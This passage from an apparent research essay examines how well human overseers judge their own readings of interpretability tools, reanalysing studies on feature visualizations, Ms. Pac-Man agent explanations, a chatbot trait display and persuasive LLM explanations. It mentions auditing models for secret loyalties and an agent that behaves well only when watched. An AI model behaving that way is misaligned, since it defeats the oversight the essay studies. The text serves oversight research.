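Scoring an auditor's credences on a fixed list of claims directly, as Karvonen and colleagues did, measures only type 1 performance. To measure type 2 performance, the analyst has to convert each credence into an answer and a confidence in that answer, then check whether confidence was higher for the right answers. For example, a 20% credence in "this model has a secret loyalty" is in effect a "no" with 80% confidence. With two possible answers and a good number of both true and false claims, the analyst can again use M-ratio.

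Audits usually produce only a few findings per person, but pooling findings across people can make auditors seem able to tell which of their own findings are wrong when none of them can. Suppose one auditor gives 90% to each of ten findings, nine of which are right, and another gives 50% to each of ten findings, five of which are right. Each auditor is equally confident in all their findings, right or wrong, so each has an AUROC2 of 0.5. Pooled together, their 20 findings form the same table as Ben's, with an AUROC2 of 0.74. The difference in confidence between the two auditors would help an employer decide which auditor to believe, but not which of that auditor's findings to check.

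## Predicting which image activates a unit: the feature visualization experiments

Between 2020 and 2023, overlapping groups of researchers, most of them in Tübingen, ran three studies in which people predicted the activations of units in image-classifying networks. Participants looked at visualizations of one unit, chose which of two new images activated it more, and rated their confidence in each choice. Unlike most audits, this task has exact answers and allows many trials per person.

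These studies resemble psychophysics experiments in form, but they come from an earlier period of interpretability research. The networks they tested only classify photographs, and an overseer of a modern language model rarely needs to know what a single unit responds to.

### The first study

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used Inception V1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Each unit they studied scanned the whole picture for some pattern, and its activation was its average response across the picture.

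Each trial showed nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it very little. Between them were two photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Participants recorded their answer and their confidence with a single click, on a number from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident) next to the photograph they chose. The screen then showed the right answer.

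In one condition, the reference images were synthetic feature visualizations made to activate the unit as strongly or as weakly as possible. In another, they were natural photographs from a standard collection that happened to have the same effect. The researchers had intended these photographs as a simple baseline. In a third condition, participants saw no reference images.

Ten people familiar with this kind of network completed 45 trials in each condition. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with natural images, and close to chance (50%) with no images. When they answered correctly, they were very confident much more often with natural images than with synthetic ones, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

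A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results, with accuracy of 72% for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones in the same layout. With just one reference image, accuracy fell to about 64% for synthetic images and 73% for natural ones. Ten participants were experts and 13 were lay people, who were told the task was to find the "favorite images" of a computer program. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.44), which surprised the researchers.

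This is limited evidence about overseers. With only 23 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between experts and lay people. Participants mostly had to match visual patterns, with feedback after every answer. Knowing how a network works may not help much with that, but it could help much more with deciding whether a model has a hidden motive. The researchers also compared the two groups only on type 1 performance, not on how well they knew which of their answers were wrong.

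Some participants' comments suggest that this would have been worth testing. Four said their first gut feeling about the synthetic images was more reliable. The researchers, looking through the trials afterwards, were often surprised that people had found the right image and could not explain how. If people can answer correctly without knowing what they have recognized, their confidence may depend on whether they can name a feature rather than on whether they are right.

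### What the higher confidence shows

The higher confidence with natural images might look like better metacognition. To see why it isn't, it helps to convert the accuracies to d′. The overseers in the earlier examples judged one test run at a time, but these participants compared two images. Suppose that each image gives them noisy evidence with a standard deviation of 1, that the strongly activating image gives d′ more evidence on average, and that they choose the image with more evidence. The difference between two noisy values has a standard deviation of √2, so:

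accuracy = Φ(d′ / √2)

d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

With synthetic images, d′ is √2 × 0.915, or about 1.29. With natural images, it is √2 × 1.405, or about 1.99. (This assumes that people had no preference for one position on the screen. It also converts an average over people and units, which is not exactly the same as averaging each person's d′.)

Natural images therefore gave people much better evidence. In the signal detection model, better evidence tends to lie further from the criterion, so confidence on correct trials should rise even if people are no better at judging whether their answers are right. An ideal rater's AUROC2 would also rise, from 0.78 to 0.88.

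But the reported comparison doesn't get as far as AUROC2, because it leaves out the wrong answers. Imagine a participant who gets 41 of 45 trials right with natural images and 37 of 45 with synthetic ones, and who says "very confident" this often:

| Reference images | Right answers | Very confident when right | Wrong answers | Very confident when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 41 | 37 | 4 | 4 |
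| Synthetic | 37 | 20 | 8 | 1 |

This person fits the published pattern. They are more accurate with natural images, and they are very confident on 90% of correct trials, compared with 54% for synthetic images. But with natural images they are also very confident about every mistake. If we combine the two lower confidence ratings, their AUROC2 is 0.45 with natural images and 0.71 with synthetic ones. These counts are invented, and the real participants may have been nothing like this, but we can't rule out that they were from their confidence on correct trials alone.

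In an appendix, Borowski and colleagues charted the confidence ratings on incorrect trials separately for each kind of reference image. But their text does not compare those ratings with the ones on correct trials, and they did not calculate d′, AUROC2 or M-ratio. They wanted to find out which images are more informative, and accuracy was enough for that.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

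Supporters of feature visualization had an answer to the first study. Photographs of dogs contain both eyes and faces, so they can't show which of the two a unit responds to, whereas a synthetic image might isolate the eye. If so, synthetic images should be especially useful for predicting how covering part of a picture changes a unit's activation.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with the same network. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more and again rated their confidence from 1 to 3.

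The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and kept the data of the 250 who passed attention checks. Each worker completed 18 main trials without feedback and saw at most one kind of reference image. Workers were right 60% of the time without reference images, and 66% to 68% of the time with synthetic images, natural images, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Two of the researchers also did the task, and were only one to six percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers.

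The workers who scored 60% had no information about the unit, so they must have used the photograph itself. A simple rule, choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied part of the picture, is right 63% of the time. The workers' choices agreed more with a program that predicts where people look than with any other simple strategy the researchers tried. Someone may therefore feel sure of an answer because one square covers the dog and the other covers grass, whatever the visualization shows. An experiment on overseers would need a condition without the tool to measure how much of their confidence comes from the tool.

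On one of the 18 units, people did clearly worse than chance, so something systematically misled them. Low confidence would have been valuable on such trials. As in the first study, an appendix charts the confidence ratings on incorrect trials for each kind of reference image, but the text doesn't analyse them or compare them with the ratings on correct trials.

The same paper contains a replication of the first study with 260 crowd workers, who were right 84% of the time with natural images and 65% with synthetic ones. They seemed more confident with synthetic images than the people in the laboratory, even though they were less accurate. One possible reason is that each crowd worker saw only one kind of image. People in the laboratory saw both, so they may have saved their highest confidence ratings for the natural images, which were easier. If so, average confidence depends as much on what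 else a person has seen as on the tool.

| Experiment | Reference images | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between photographs, laboratory, 10 people | Natural | 92% | 1.99 |
| | Synthetic | 82% | 1.29 |
| Same task, laboratory, 23 people | Natural | 91% | 1.90 |
| | Synthetic | 72% | 0.82 |
| Same task, 260 crowd workers | Natural | 84% | 1.41 |
| | Synthetic | 65% | 0.54 |
| Covering part of a photograph, 250 crowd workers | None | 60% | 0.36 |
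| | Any visualization | 66–68% | 0.58–0.66 |

### Nine networks, and confidence compared with accuracy

In the third study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the original task to find out whether larger and newer networks are easier to understand. They tested nine networks, the largest with about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. For each network and kind of reference image, at least 63 crowd workers each completed 40 trials with feedback. Accuracy with natural images was about 80% for every network, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1).

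This study comes closest to measuring metacognitive sensitivity. In an appendix, the researchers compared the accuracy of the lowest-confidence and highest-confidence answers. The highest-confidence answers were right more often for almost all the networks with natural images, but for only two networks, "if at all", with synthetic images.

The task was harder with synthetic images, but that probably doesn't fully explain this result. In the replication, crowd workers were right 65% of the time with synthetic images. If an ideal rater with that accuracy gave the lowest confidence rating to the third of answers with the weakest evidence and the highest to the third with the strongest, they would be right about 54% of the time at the lowest rating and 77% at the highest. Difficulty weakens the relationship between confidence and accuracy, but a gap of that size should still be visible in thousands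 of answers.

So there is some evidence that people using feature visualizations had little idea which of their answers were wrong, but it is only suggestive because the comparison pools answers from different people. If some workers rate their confidence as 3 on every answer and are no more accurate than the rest, they weaken any relationship between confidence and accuracy in the pooled data. With natural images, pooling could have created a relationship that no individual shows, as with the two auditors whose credences were fixed at 90% and 50%. The researchers did not calculate AUROC2 or M-ratio. Calculating either one separately for each person could have addressed both problems.

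The study also shows how quickly experience with a unit can become misleading. The main experiment used two photographs from the extremes of a unit's response. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the task with photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations, which are still unusually strong. Accuracy fell sharply with natural images and almost to chance with synthetic ones. The units people understood best in the main experiment were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder version.

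An overseer who checked their understanding of a unit on its most extreme examples could therefore become confident for good reason, and then be wrong about more ordinary inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues report how accuracy changed with difficulty, but not whether people's confidence fell along with their accuracy. This would be useful to know, because a drop in confidence would give an overseer some warning.

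### What the released data would allow

All three studies released their data. The 2023 data set has more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check. Each includes the participant's choice, confidence rating and response time. Since the task has two options and a known correct answer, an analyst could calculate M-ratio from this data set.

The main limitation is the number of trials per person. At 80% accuracy, someone with 40 trials makes only eight mistakes, which is too few for a useful individual score. But 63 people with 40 trials each provide 2,520 answers per condition, so a hierarchical estimate for the group is more realistic. Fleming's simulations suggest a minimum of about 50 trials per person with 20 people. Forty trials with a larger group might be enough, but the analyst should simulate that design first.

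The first study has 45 trials per condition but only ten people in its main experiment. With natural images, they made about 36 mistakes in total. A group estimate based on so few mistakes would be very uncertain.

The occlusion study, with 18 trials per person, also has too few trials to score individuals reliably. At 67% accuracy, a person gets about 12 answers right and six wrong. The standard error of their AUROC2 would be roughly 0.15, while an ideal rater at that accuracy would score only 0.64, so the analyst could not distinguish perfect insight from none. M-ratio would be even less reliable at such a low d′.

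Averaging over 50 people, however, reduces the standard error of AUROC2 to about 0.02. Unlike in the other two studies, the four kinds of visualization in the occlusion study led to almost the same accuracy, so difficulty could not easily explain a difference in AUROC2 between them. With 50 people per condition, a difference of about 0.06 or more should be detectable. Comparing them would be an easy way to find out whether some visualizations help people recognize their own mistakes even when they don't help them make fewer.

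The units in these experiments varied a lot in difficulty, which would inflate M-ratio. Participants in the first and third studies also found out after every trial whether they had been right, so they could learn when to be confident. An overseer who reads the internals of a new model may never get this feedback, and might do worse.

### Clear pictures that mislead

People can also be confidently wrong about a visualization because nothing in the picture shows that it is misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) demonstrated an extreme case in *Don't trust your eyes*. They altered networks so that their visualizations showed arbitrary pictures while their behaviour on photographs hardly changed, then looked for a similar problem in an ordinary network.

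The researchers used units in the last layer of Inception V1, where each unit is known to stand for one category. If a visualization of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, so the activations for a cat visualization differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for a pizza photograph would. The similarity rose only in the last third. So a picture can activate a unit strongly and look like a sensible example of its category, but do so through different earlier units than photographs do.

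Their mathematical argument is about how well anyone could predict a unit's activation on a new image from knowing its extremes. They treat the unit as a function f that converts an image into an activation, and assume that feature visualization works perfectly, so that it gives the images with the lowest and highest activations and the values of those activations.

Take a simplified unit whose input is a single number between 0 and 1. Its activation is lowest, at 0, when the input is 0, and highest, at 1, when the input is 1. Here are two functions that fit:

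f₁(x) = 0 up to x = 0.5, then 2x − 1

f₂(x) = 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1

The functions f₁ and f₂ have the same visualization, but at x = 0.5, f₁ is at its minimum and f₂ is at its maximum. Any prediction for that input will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two functions, which is no better than always guessing the halfway value. Someone can't even tell from the visualization whether the activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

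Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same problem exists for neural networks in general. For any unit and any method of making predictions from its visualization, another possible unit has the same visualization but activations that the method predicts no better than the halfway guess does. Knowing that a unit's function always rises, or that it is made of straight pieces, doesn't help. Of the kinds of function they considered, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input always allow exact predictions.

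The researchers give two reasons why the theorem is consistent with people being right 82% of the time in the first study. First, the experiment used only photographs from the extremes of a unit's response, which makes the task easier than predicting the response to any image. Second, the theorem doesn't imply that people will be wrong about every unit. Their way of interpreting pictures may suit a particular unit, but then there is another possible unit with the same visualization for which it fails. The researchers add that an observer currently can't know in advance which of the two they are looking at.

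If two units have identical visualizations, a person who sees only the visualization and a new image has the same evidence in both cases, so they have no basis for being more confident about the unit they understand correctly. They would need other evidence for that, such as tests on other images or knowledge of how the network was trained.

However, the proof covers the worst case, and real units are not chosen to mislead people. The misleading alternatives are simple functions that a network could learn, but Geirhos and colleagues say nobody knows how often training produces them. If they are rare, confidence based on how closely a new image resembles the visualization could still be a good guide. The third study's results are less encouraging, but they come from experiments, not from the theorem.

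The argument also applies to natural reference images, because two units can share their most activating photographs and respond differently to all other images. Natural images are ordinary photographs, so they do pass the similarity test. The researchers suggest this as one possible reason people did better with them.

A measurement of the unit itself might warn people when they are likely to be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues found one weak candidate in the data from the third study. They adjusted a photograph step by step to activate a unit more strongly. Units tended to be easier for people to interpret when the direction of adjustment changed less during the first steps (the correlation between change of direction and accuracy was −0.36 across 84 units). But a measure of how straight the whole path was had no relationship with accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues had also tried to predict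 which units people would find easy, using how concentrated or how rare a unit's activity was, and found no reliable relationship. An overseer could not yet use any of these measures to decide how confident to be.

### Later work on vision features

More recent vision research studies features found by sparse autoencoders rather than individual units, and partly replaces human participants with language models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test from research on text. A captioning model describes small patches of images. A language model uses these captions, and how strongly each patch activates a feature, to explain what the feature seems to detect. A language model then predicts how strongly patches from other images activate the feature, using only that explanation and the new patches' captions. The score is the correlation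 between the predicted and actual activations.

This is still a test of prediction, like the one Borowski and colleagues gave to people, but it requires many graded predictions instead of a choice between two extremes. Half of the test images are random, so an explanation that fits only the strongest examples should score worse. The researchers also checked the score in a user study. The score did not correlate with standard measures of sparse autoencoders, such as how accurately they reconstruct activations or how few features are active at once, and those measures did not correlate with each other. A good result on one of them therefore gives an overseer little reason to be more confident in a feature.

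The experiments with crowd workers were slower and more expensive than automatic scoring, but they recorded a human confidence rating for every answer. A score produced by a language model cannot replace those ratings, because it does not measure whether a person who reads the explanation can tell when it is wrong.

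## Comparing tools: goals of a game-playing agent and traits of a chatbot

Data scientists, like crowd workers, also misread interpretability tools. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census data. The researchers had added six common problems to the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, so that predicted income jumped at that age. Each participant used one of two tools that chart how much each feature, such as age or education, contributes to a prediction. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The researchers then surveyed 197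 people with machine learning experience and gave 97 of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident in the explanations and just as willing to deploy the model. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% of participants could accurately say what its scores meant. People who were more confident that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (r = 0.49), but this correlation compares different people, so it doesn't show whether a person is more confident in their right readings than in their wrong ones.

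The two tools in that study served similar purposes. Comparing more varied tools can test whether some raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

### Guessing an agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation for programs that play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. The researchers trained four agents on the game, each with a different reward. The first earned a point for each dot it ate. The second earned points for eating energy pills, and for eating ghosts while a pill had made them vulnerable. The third earned reward for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive,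 so it learned to lose a life as quickly as possible.

The researchers showed 100 people moments from the game with an explanation of an agent's decisions, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. This is closer to an overseer's work than predicting which photograph activates a unit, and the researchers still know the right answer. Each person answered four questions with each kind of explanation, for a total of 400 answers for each kind, and rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. Someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time.

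Two of the explanations concern what might happen next in the game. One is a video of what the agent did during training from a similar point in the game. The other summarizes, in text and a chart, the rewards the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps. Agents of this kind normally estimate only the sum of their future rewards. In a separate paper, Towers, Du and colleagues modified the estimate to predict each future reward separately.

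The remaining explanations cover only the agent's next move. A saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most influence the move, and the next-action text describes the move in words.

The table gives accuracy at each confidence level, with the number of answers in brackets. The AUROC2 values follow from these counts, with everyone's answers pooled.

| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident | All | AUROC2 |
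|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 80% (5) | 31% (32) | 49% (92) | 56% (213) | 60% (58) | 53% | 0.56 |
| Reward summary | 56% (16) | 31% (72) | 33% (132) | 37% (149) | 35% (31) | 35% | 0.51 |
| Next-action text | 56% (9) | 29% (42) | 29% (129) | 30% (172) | 21% (48) | 29% | 0.47 |
| Saliency map | 21% (14) | 17% (83) | 25% (115) | 24% (143) | 24% (45) | 23% | 0.53 |

### Confidence without accuracy

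The next-action text is the best example of a tool that makes people more confident without making them more accurate. People were "confident" or "very confident" in 55% of their answers with the text and 45% with the reward summary, but they were right only 29% of the time with the text, compared with 35% with the summary. The difference in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance.

People also gave each kind of explanation an overall rating from 1 to 5 for how well it helped them understand the agent's goal. They rated the next-action text (3.50) almost as high as the video (3.56), although they were right far more often with the video. They gave the reward summary only 3.01.

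One possible reason is that people find a sentence about the next move easy to understand and mistake that for understanding the agent. A move to the left could serve any of the four goals, so people have to guess the goal themselves. With this text, they chose "survive" 144 times out of 400 and "eat pills and ghosts" only 59 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agent was doing something sensible. This would also explain why people seemed to do well on the agent that really was trying to survive, which they identified 46.5% of the time. Someone who ignored the explanation and chose "survive" at the same overall rate would have been right about that agent 36% of the time.

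The reward summary requires some idea of what an expected reward is, and people found it difficult. But it contains one simple clue, because only the agent trying to lose a life expected negative rewards. People identified that agent about half the time and did little better than chance on the others. If those who noticed the minus signs had been more confident in those answers than in their others, confidence should have risen with accuracy. It hardly did, so their low confidence may have been a reaction to the format.

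People did no better with saliency maps than they would have by guessing. With the maps, 67 people got at least one of their four questions right and five got three or more right, compared with about 68 and five expected from guessing. Yet people were "confident" or "very confident" in 47% of these answers. Towers and colleagues think the maps misled people, because the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. A map is only useful here if people and the network agree on which parts of the screen matter for each goal. However, if everyone had guessed, the most popular answer would still have had roughly a one in three chance of being wrong for all four goals. There is stronger evidence that the maps misled people about the agent that tried to lose a life, which they mistook for the dot-eater in 37 of 100 answers.

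The experiment had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the tools made people more confident than the game screen alone would have. Everyone saw all four explanations, so they may have rated their confidence partly by comparing them. The researchers' conclusion that people were overconfident is reasonable for "very confident" answers that were right 21% of the time, but participants didn't give their confidence as probabilities, so their calibration can't be measured exactly.

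### Did confidence pick out the right answers?

Towers and colleagues report that accuracy rose with confidence for the video, fell for the next-action text and was unrelated to confidence for the reward summary. The fall is doubtful because accuracy with the next-action text was almost the same at the three middle confidence levels, which contain 343 of the 400 answers. The apparent decline comes from nine answers at the lowest level and 48 at the highest. The standard error of each AUROC2 is about 0.03, so the value of 0.47 for the next-action text is well within the range expected if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, as are the values for the saliency map and the reward summary.

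People who are close to guessing can't be expected to have a high AUROC2, but they could recognize that they are guessing and report low confidence throughout. People using the next-action text and the saliency map mostly didn't do this.

The video is a fairer test because people learned something from it. Its AUROC2 of 0.56 is about two standard errors above 0.5, but still low. If people recognized the goal in 38% of cases and guessed in the rest, they would be right 53% of the time. If they also knew when they were guessing, their AUROC2 would be 0.85. A realistic benchmark would be lower, because people often half-recognize something, but 0.56 is still far below 0.85.

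People's errors with the video may explain why. In 46 of 100 answers, they mistook the dot-eater for the agent that pursued pills and ghosts, which was more often than they identified it correctly. An agent that hunts ghosts also eats many dots, so a clip of either agent may look like clear evidence of the wrong goal. The researchers also note that their agents sometimes played badly, which would make the goal harder to infer from a clip.

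With the video, the reward summary and the next-action text, people were right in 18 of the 30 answers they gave with the lowest confidence, compared with about 11 expected from their overall accuracy. A few people may have read the scale backwards, or it could be chance. The individual responses are available, so this would be easy to check.

With four questions per explanation, a separate AUROC2 for each person would be mostly noise. The pooled values could reflect differences between people, but these were probably small, because people's average confidence was only very weakly related to their accuracy. The strong correlation Kaur and colleagues found between confidence and accuracy does not seem to hold generally.

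The video, the best of the four explanations, depends least on the agent's internals because it mainly shows what the agent did. Overseers often examine internals because they do not trust behaviour alone, and an agent that behaved well only when watched could produce a reassuring video. So the experiment does not show that people can judge their own readings of internals when the tool is good enough.

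### How a display of chatbot traits works

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested a tool that does read internals. They built it for people who design their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The tool predicts the chatbot's personality from the activations the prompt produces, before the chatbot has written anything.

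For example, the researchers had one language model write five pairs of system prompts for empathy. One prompt in each pair asked for compassion and the other for detachment. The model also wrote 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job. The researchers gave every combination of prompt and situation to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the small model behind the chatbots, and recorded its activations as it wrote 400 replies. A third model graded the replies so that the researchers could discard those that did not show the intended trait.

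They averaged the activations for the compassionate replies and subtracted the average for the detached ones. The result, b, is a direction in the model's activations that runs from detachment to compassion. When someone writes a new system prompt, the tool takes the activation at the end of the prompt, a, and calculates how far it extends in that direction:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If b is (3, 4) and a is (2, 1), then s is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5, or 2. The tool divides s by the highest score that the researchers obtained from prompts written to be as empathetic as possible. If the highest score was 8, the display shows the chatbot as 25% empathetic. A negative score counts as "unempathetic".

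The researchers did this for eight traits, including sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree), toxicity and hallucination (making things up). The display is a ring of wedges, where a longer wedge means a stronger trait.

To validate the scores, they generated prompts that asked for each trait at five strengths and checked how well the scores followed the requested strength. Five traits had an R² between 0.73 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit. Sycophancy scored below 0.6, and hallucination only 0.34. But the display draws all the wedges the same way, so users can't see that they should trust the hallucination wedge less than the toxicity wedge. The check also didn't test whether the scores matched how the chatbots went on to behave.

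### What the display changed

Eighty people each designed a chatbot to give emotional support. They wrote a system prompt, predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each trait, and rated how well they could predict unintended behaviour and how much they trusted the model. Then 42 of them saw the display, while the others saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and revise the prompt, and then gave the two ratings again.

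People's predictions differed systematically from the scores on 11 of the 15 trait labels that the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more honest and empathetic, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Part of the gap may come from the scales, because someone who rates a chatbot 8 out of 10 for empathy is not necessarily thinking of the most empathetic prompt the researchers could generate. The predictions still correlated with the scores, at 0.68 for empathy.

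Participants who saw the display rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. But they revised their prompts no more often than the control group, and the two groups' final chatbots had similar trait scores. In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the work, Pataranutaporn concludes that "transparency alone is not enough".

Karny and colleagues found no evidence that the display helped people anticipate unintended behaviour, but this finding is based on how well people thought they could predict it. People predicted the actual traits only once, before the display appeared, so the experiment didn't test whether the display made their predictions more accurate.

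The main positive result was that people who had seen the display reported more trust in the chatbot at the end, rating it 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the control group (p = .042). The difference was 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's d). However, the display group had already been more trusting by about 0.3 standard deviations before seeing the display, and the change in trust from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). Trust was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons with a p-value below .05. It is therefore far from clear that the display increased trust.

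### Was it overconfidence?

Karny and colleagues argue that the display did not make people overconfident. People trusted the chatbot more but did not feel better able to predict it, so the display seems to have built trust by letting them see how their prompts affected the model. The researchers think this kind of trust supports informed consent, even if people can't control or fully predict the chatbot.

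The data don't show that the display raised trust without raising people's confidence in their own judgement, though a tool could do that. Confidence in predicting unintended behaviour rose more in the display group, by about 0.32 standard deviations. This difference was not significant (p = .159), but it was larger than the one for trust. With 80 people, its 95% interval runs from a small decrease to an increase of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. On a similar question about negative behaviour, the difference was slight and in the other direction. The study was too small to tell whether the display inflated people's confidence.

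Overconfidence also depends on accuracy. If people's confidence stayed the same, the display would have made them less overconfident by improving their predictions, or more overconfident by worsening them. Determining which happened would require a second set of predictions.

Even if trust did rise, it may not have been deserved. The two groups ended up with similar chatbots, so the people who saw the display had no better reason to trust theirs. According to the display's scores, people had overestimated how honest their chatbots would be, which is a reason for less trust. One participant seems to have used the display this way. They had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, saw that the chatbot "wasn't prioritizing" this according to the display, and then caught it presenting false information. The average trust rating of 42 people can't show how many noticed such warnings.

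### The follow-up during conversations

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) ran a larger follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, in which people judged the traits after using the display. All 246 participants first chatted with a chatbot without a display. With a second chatbot, some again had no display, some saw a fixed display based on the system prompt, and some saw one that updated after every message. After each ten-minute chat, participants rated the chatbot on six traits.

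People who had a display gave ratings closer to the average trait scores during the conversation than people without one (d = −0.36, p = .008). The updating display did better than the fixed one (d = −0.32, p = .037). But the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the scores that the display is based on. They argue that participants couldn't simply copy the answer, because participants had to combine what they saw over a whole conversation. This is a fair point about copying, but it doesn't make the scores a measure of how the chatbot behaved.

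The scores may not always be accurate. Messages written to draw out empathy from a standard assistant raised its empathy score by an average of 0.66, but messages written to draw out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. In the first session, people's ratings also agreed less with the scores after ten minutes of conversation than before it. Karny and colleagues take this drop as evidence that reading a chatbot's replies doesn't reveal its underlying behaviour. It could also mean that people notice something in the replies that the scores don't measure.

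One participant looked at the updating display but decided to judge the chatbot by what it wrote. They called it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The chatbot's empathy score had been negative on every turn, so the study counts this rating as a very large error. Yet the researchers say that the replies read as supportive on the surface. If the score was wrong, the participant was right to disregard the tool, and the measure would wrongly count their rating as an error.

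The follow-up also found that people without a display grew more confident in their ability to predict the model (+0.41 on a seven-point scale, p = .046), while those with a display did not. Karny and colleagues conclude that the display tempers overconfidence. But a significant change in only one group does not establish that the groups differ, and they do not report a direct comparison of the changes. Trust also rose in the group without a display but not in the groups with one, the reverse of what they reported in the first study.

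In both studies, people rated their overall ability to predict, once before and once after. They did not say how sure they were of each trait rating, so neither study can show whether they knew which of those ratings were wrong.

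## Explanations in prose that reassure without informing

People rated a one-sentence description of Ms. Pac-Man's next move nearly as useful as a video, though the description gave them almost no information about the agent's goal. A language model can write several fluent paragraphs in support of any answer, right or wrong. Most experiments on such text concern a model's answers rather than readings of its internals, but they are still relevant to overseers because natural language autoencoders also produce readings in fluent English.

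### False trust

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who have to judge answers they can't check. They showed high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and lost part of a bonus for each one they misjudged.

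There were five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the long text R1 wrote before answering, and a third saw a short summary of the trace. A fourth group read a one-sided explanation. The researchers gave another model the problem and R1's answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The last group read a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might not.

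False trust is the share of accepted answers that are in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust | Rated helpful | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | – | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 56.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 64.0% | 0.39 |
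| One-sided | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 72.4% | 0.54 |

(The d′ values follow from the two acceptance rates.)

People found the one-sided explanation helpful more often than any other, and they also accepted the most wrong answers with it. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with it as with the two-sided explanation (p = .017). People who read the two-sided explanation accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation.

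In Palod and colleagues' figures, false trust was highest in the group without an explanation, although they also say that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. People did accept slightly more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with none (58% against 54%), but this difference could easily be due to chance, and they accepted many more right answers too.

False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. If R1 had been right 90% of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust with the one-sided explanation would have been 8% instead of 44%, even though people would have been no better at spotting mistakes.

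d′ doesn't have this problem, and it gives a somewhat different picture. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But d′ was about as high with the reasoning trace. People who read the trace were simply more willing to accept answers of both kinds. Each d′ has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so the order of the four explanations is uncertain.

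The two-sided explanation may work partly by reminding people that answers can be wrong. In one example, R1 solved an integral correctly, and the reasons given against its answer were that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or make a mistake in integration by parts. Those reasons would apply to almost any answer to that problem.

When participants read traces, whether they felt helped was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were right 56% of the time when they called the trace helpful and 67% of the time when they did not. With two-sided explanations, they were more accurate when they felt helped (64%) than when they did not (51%). However, participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, and those who had just rejected an answer may have been inclined to call the reasoning unhelpful.

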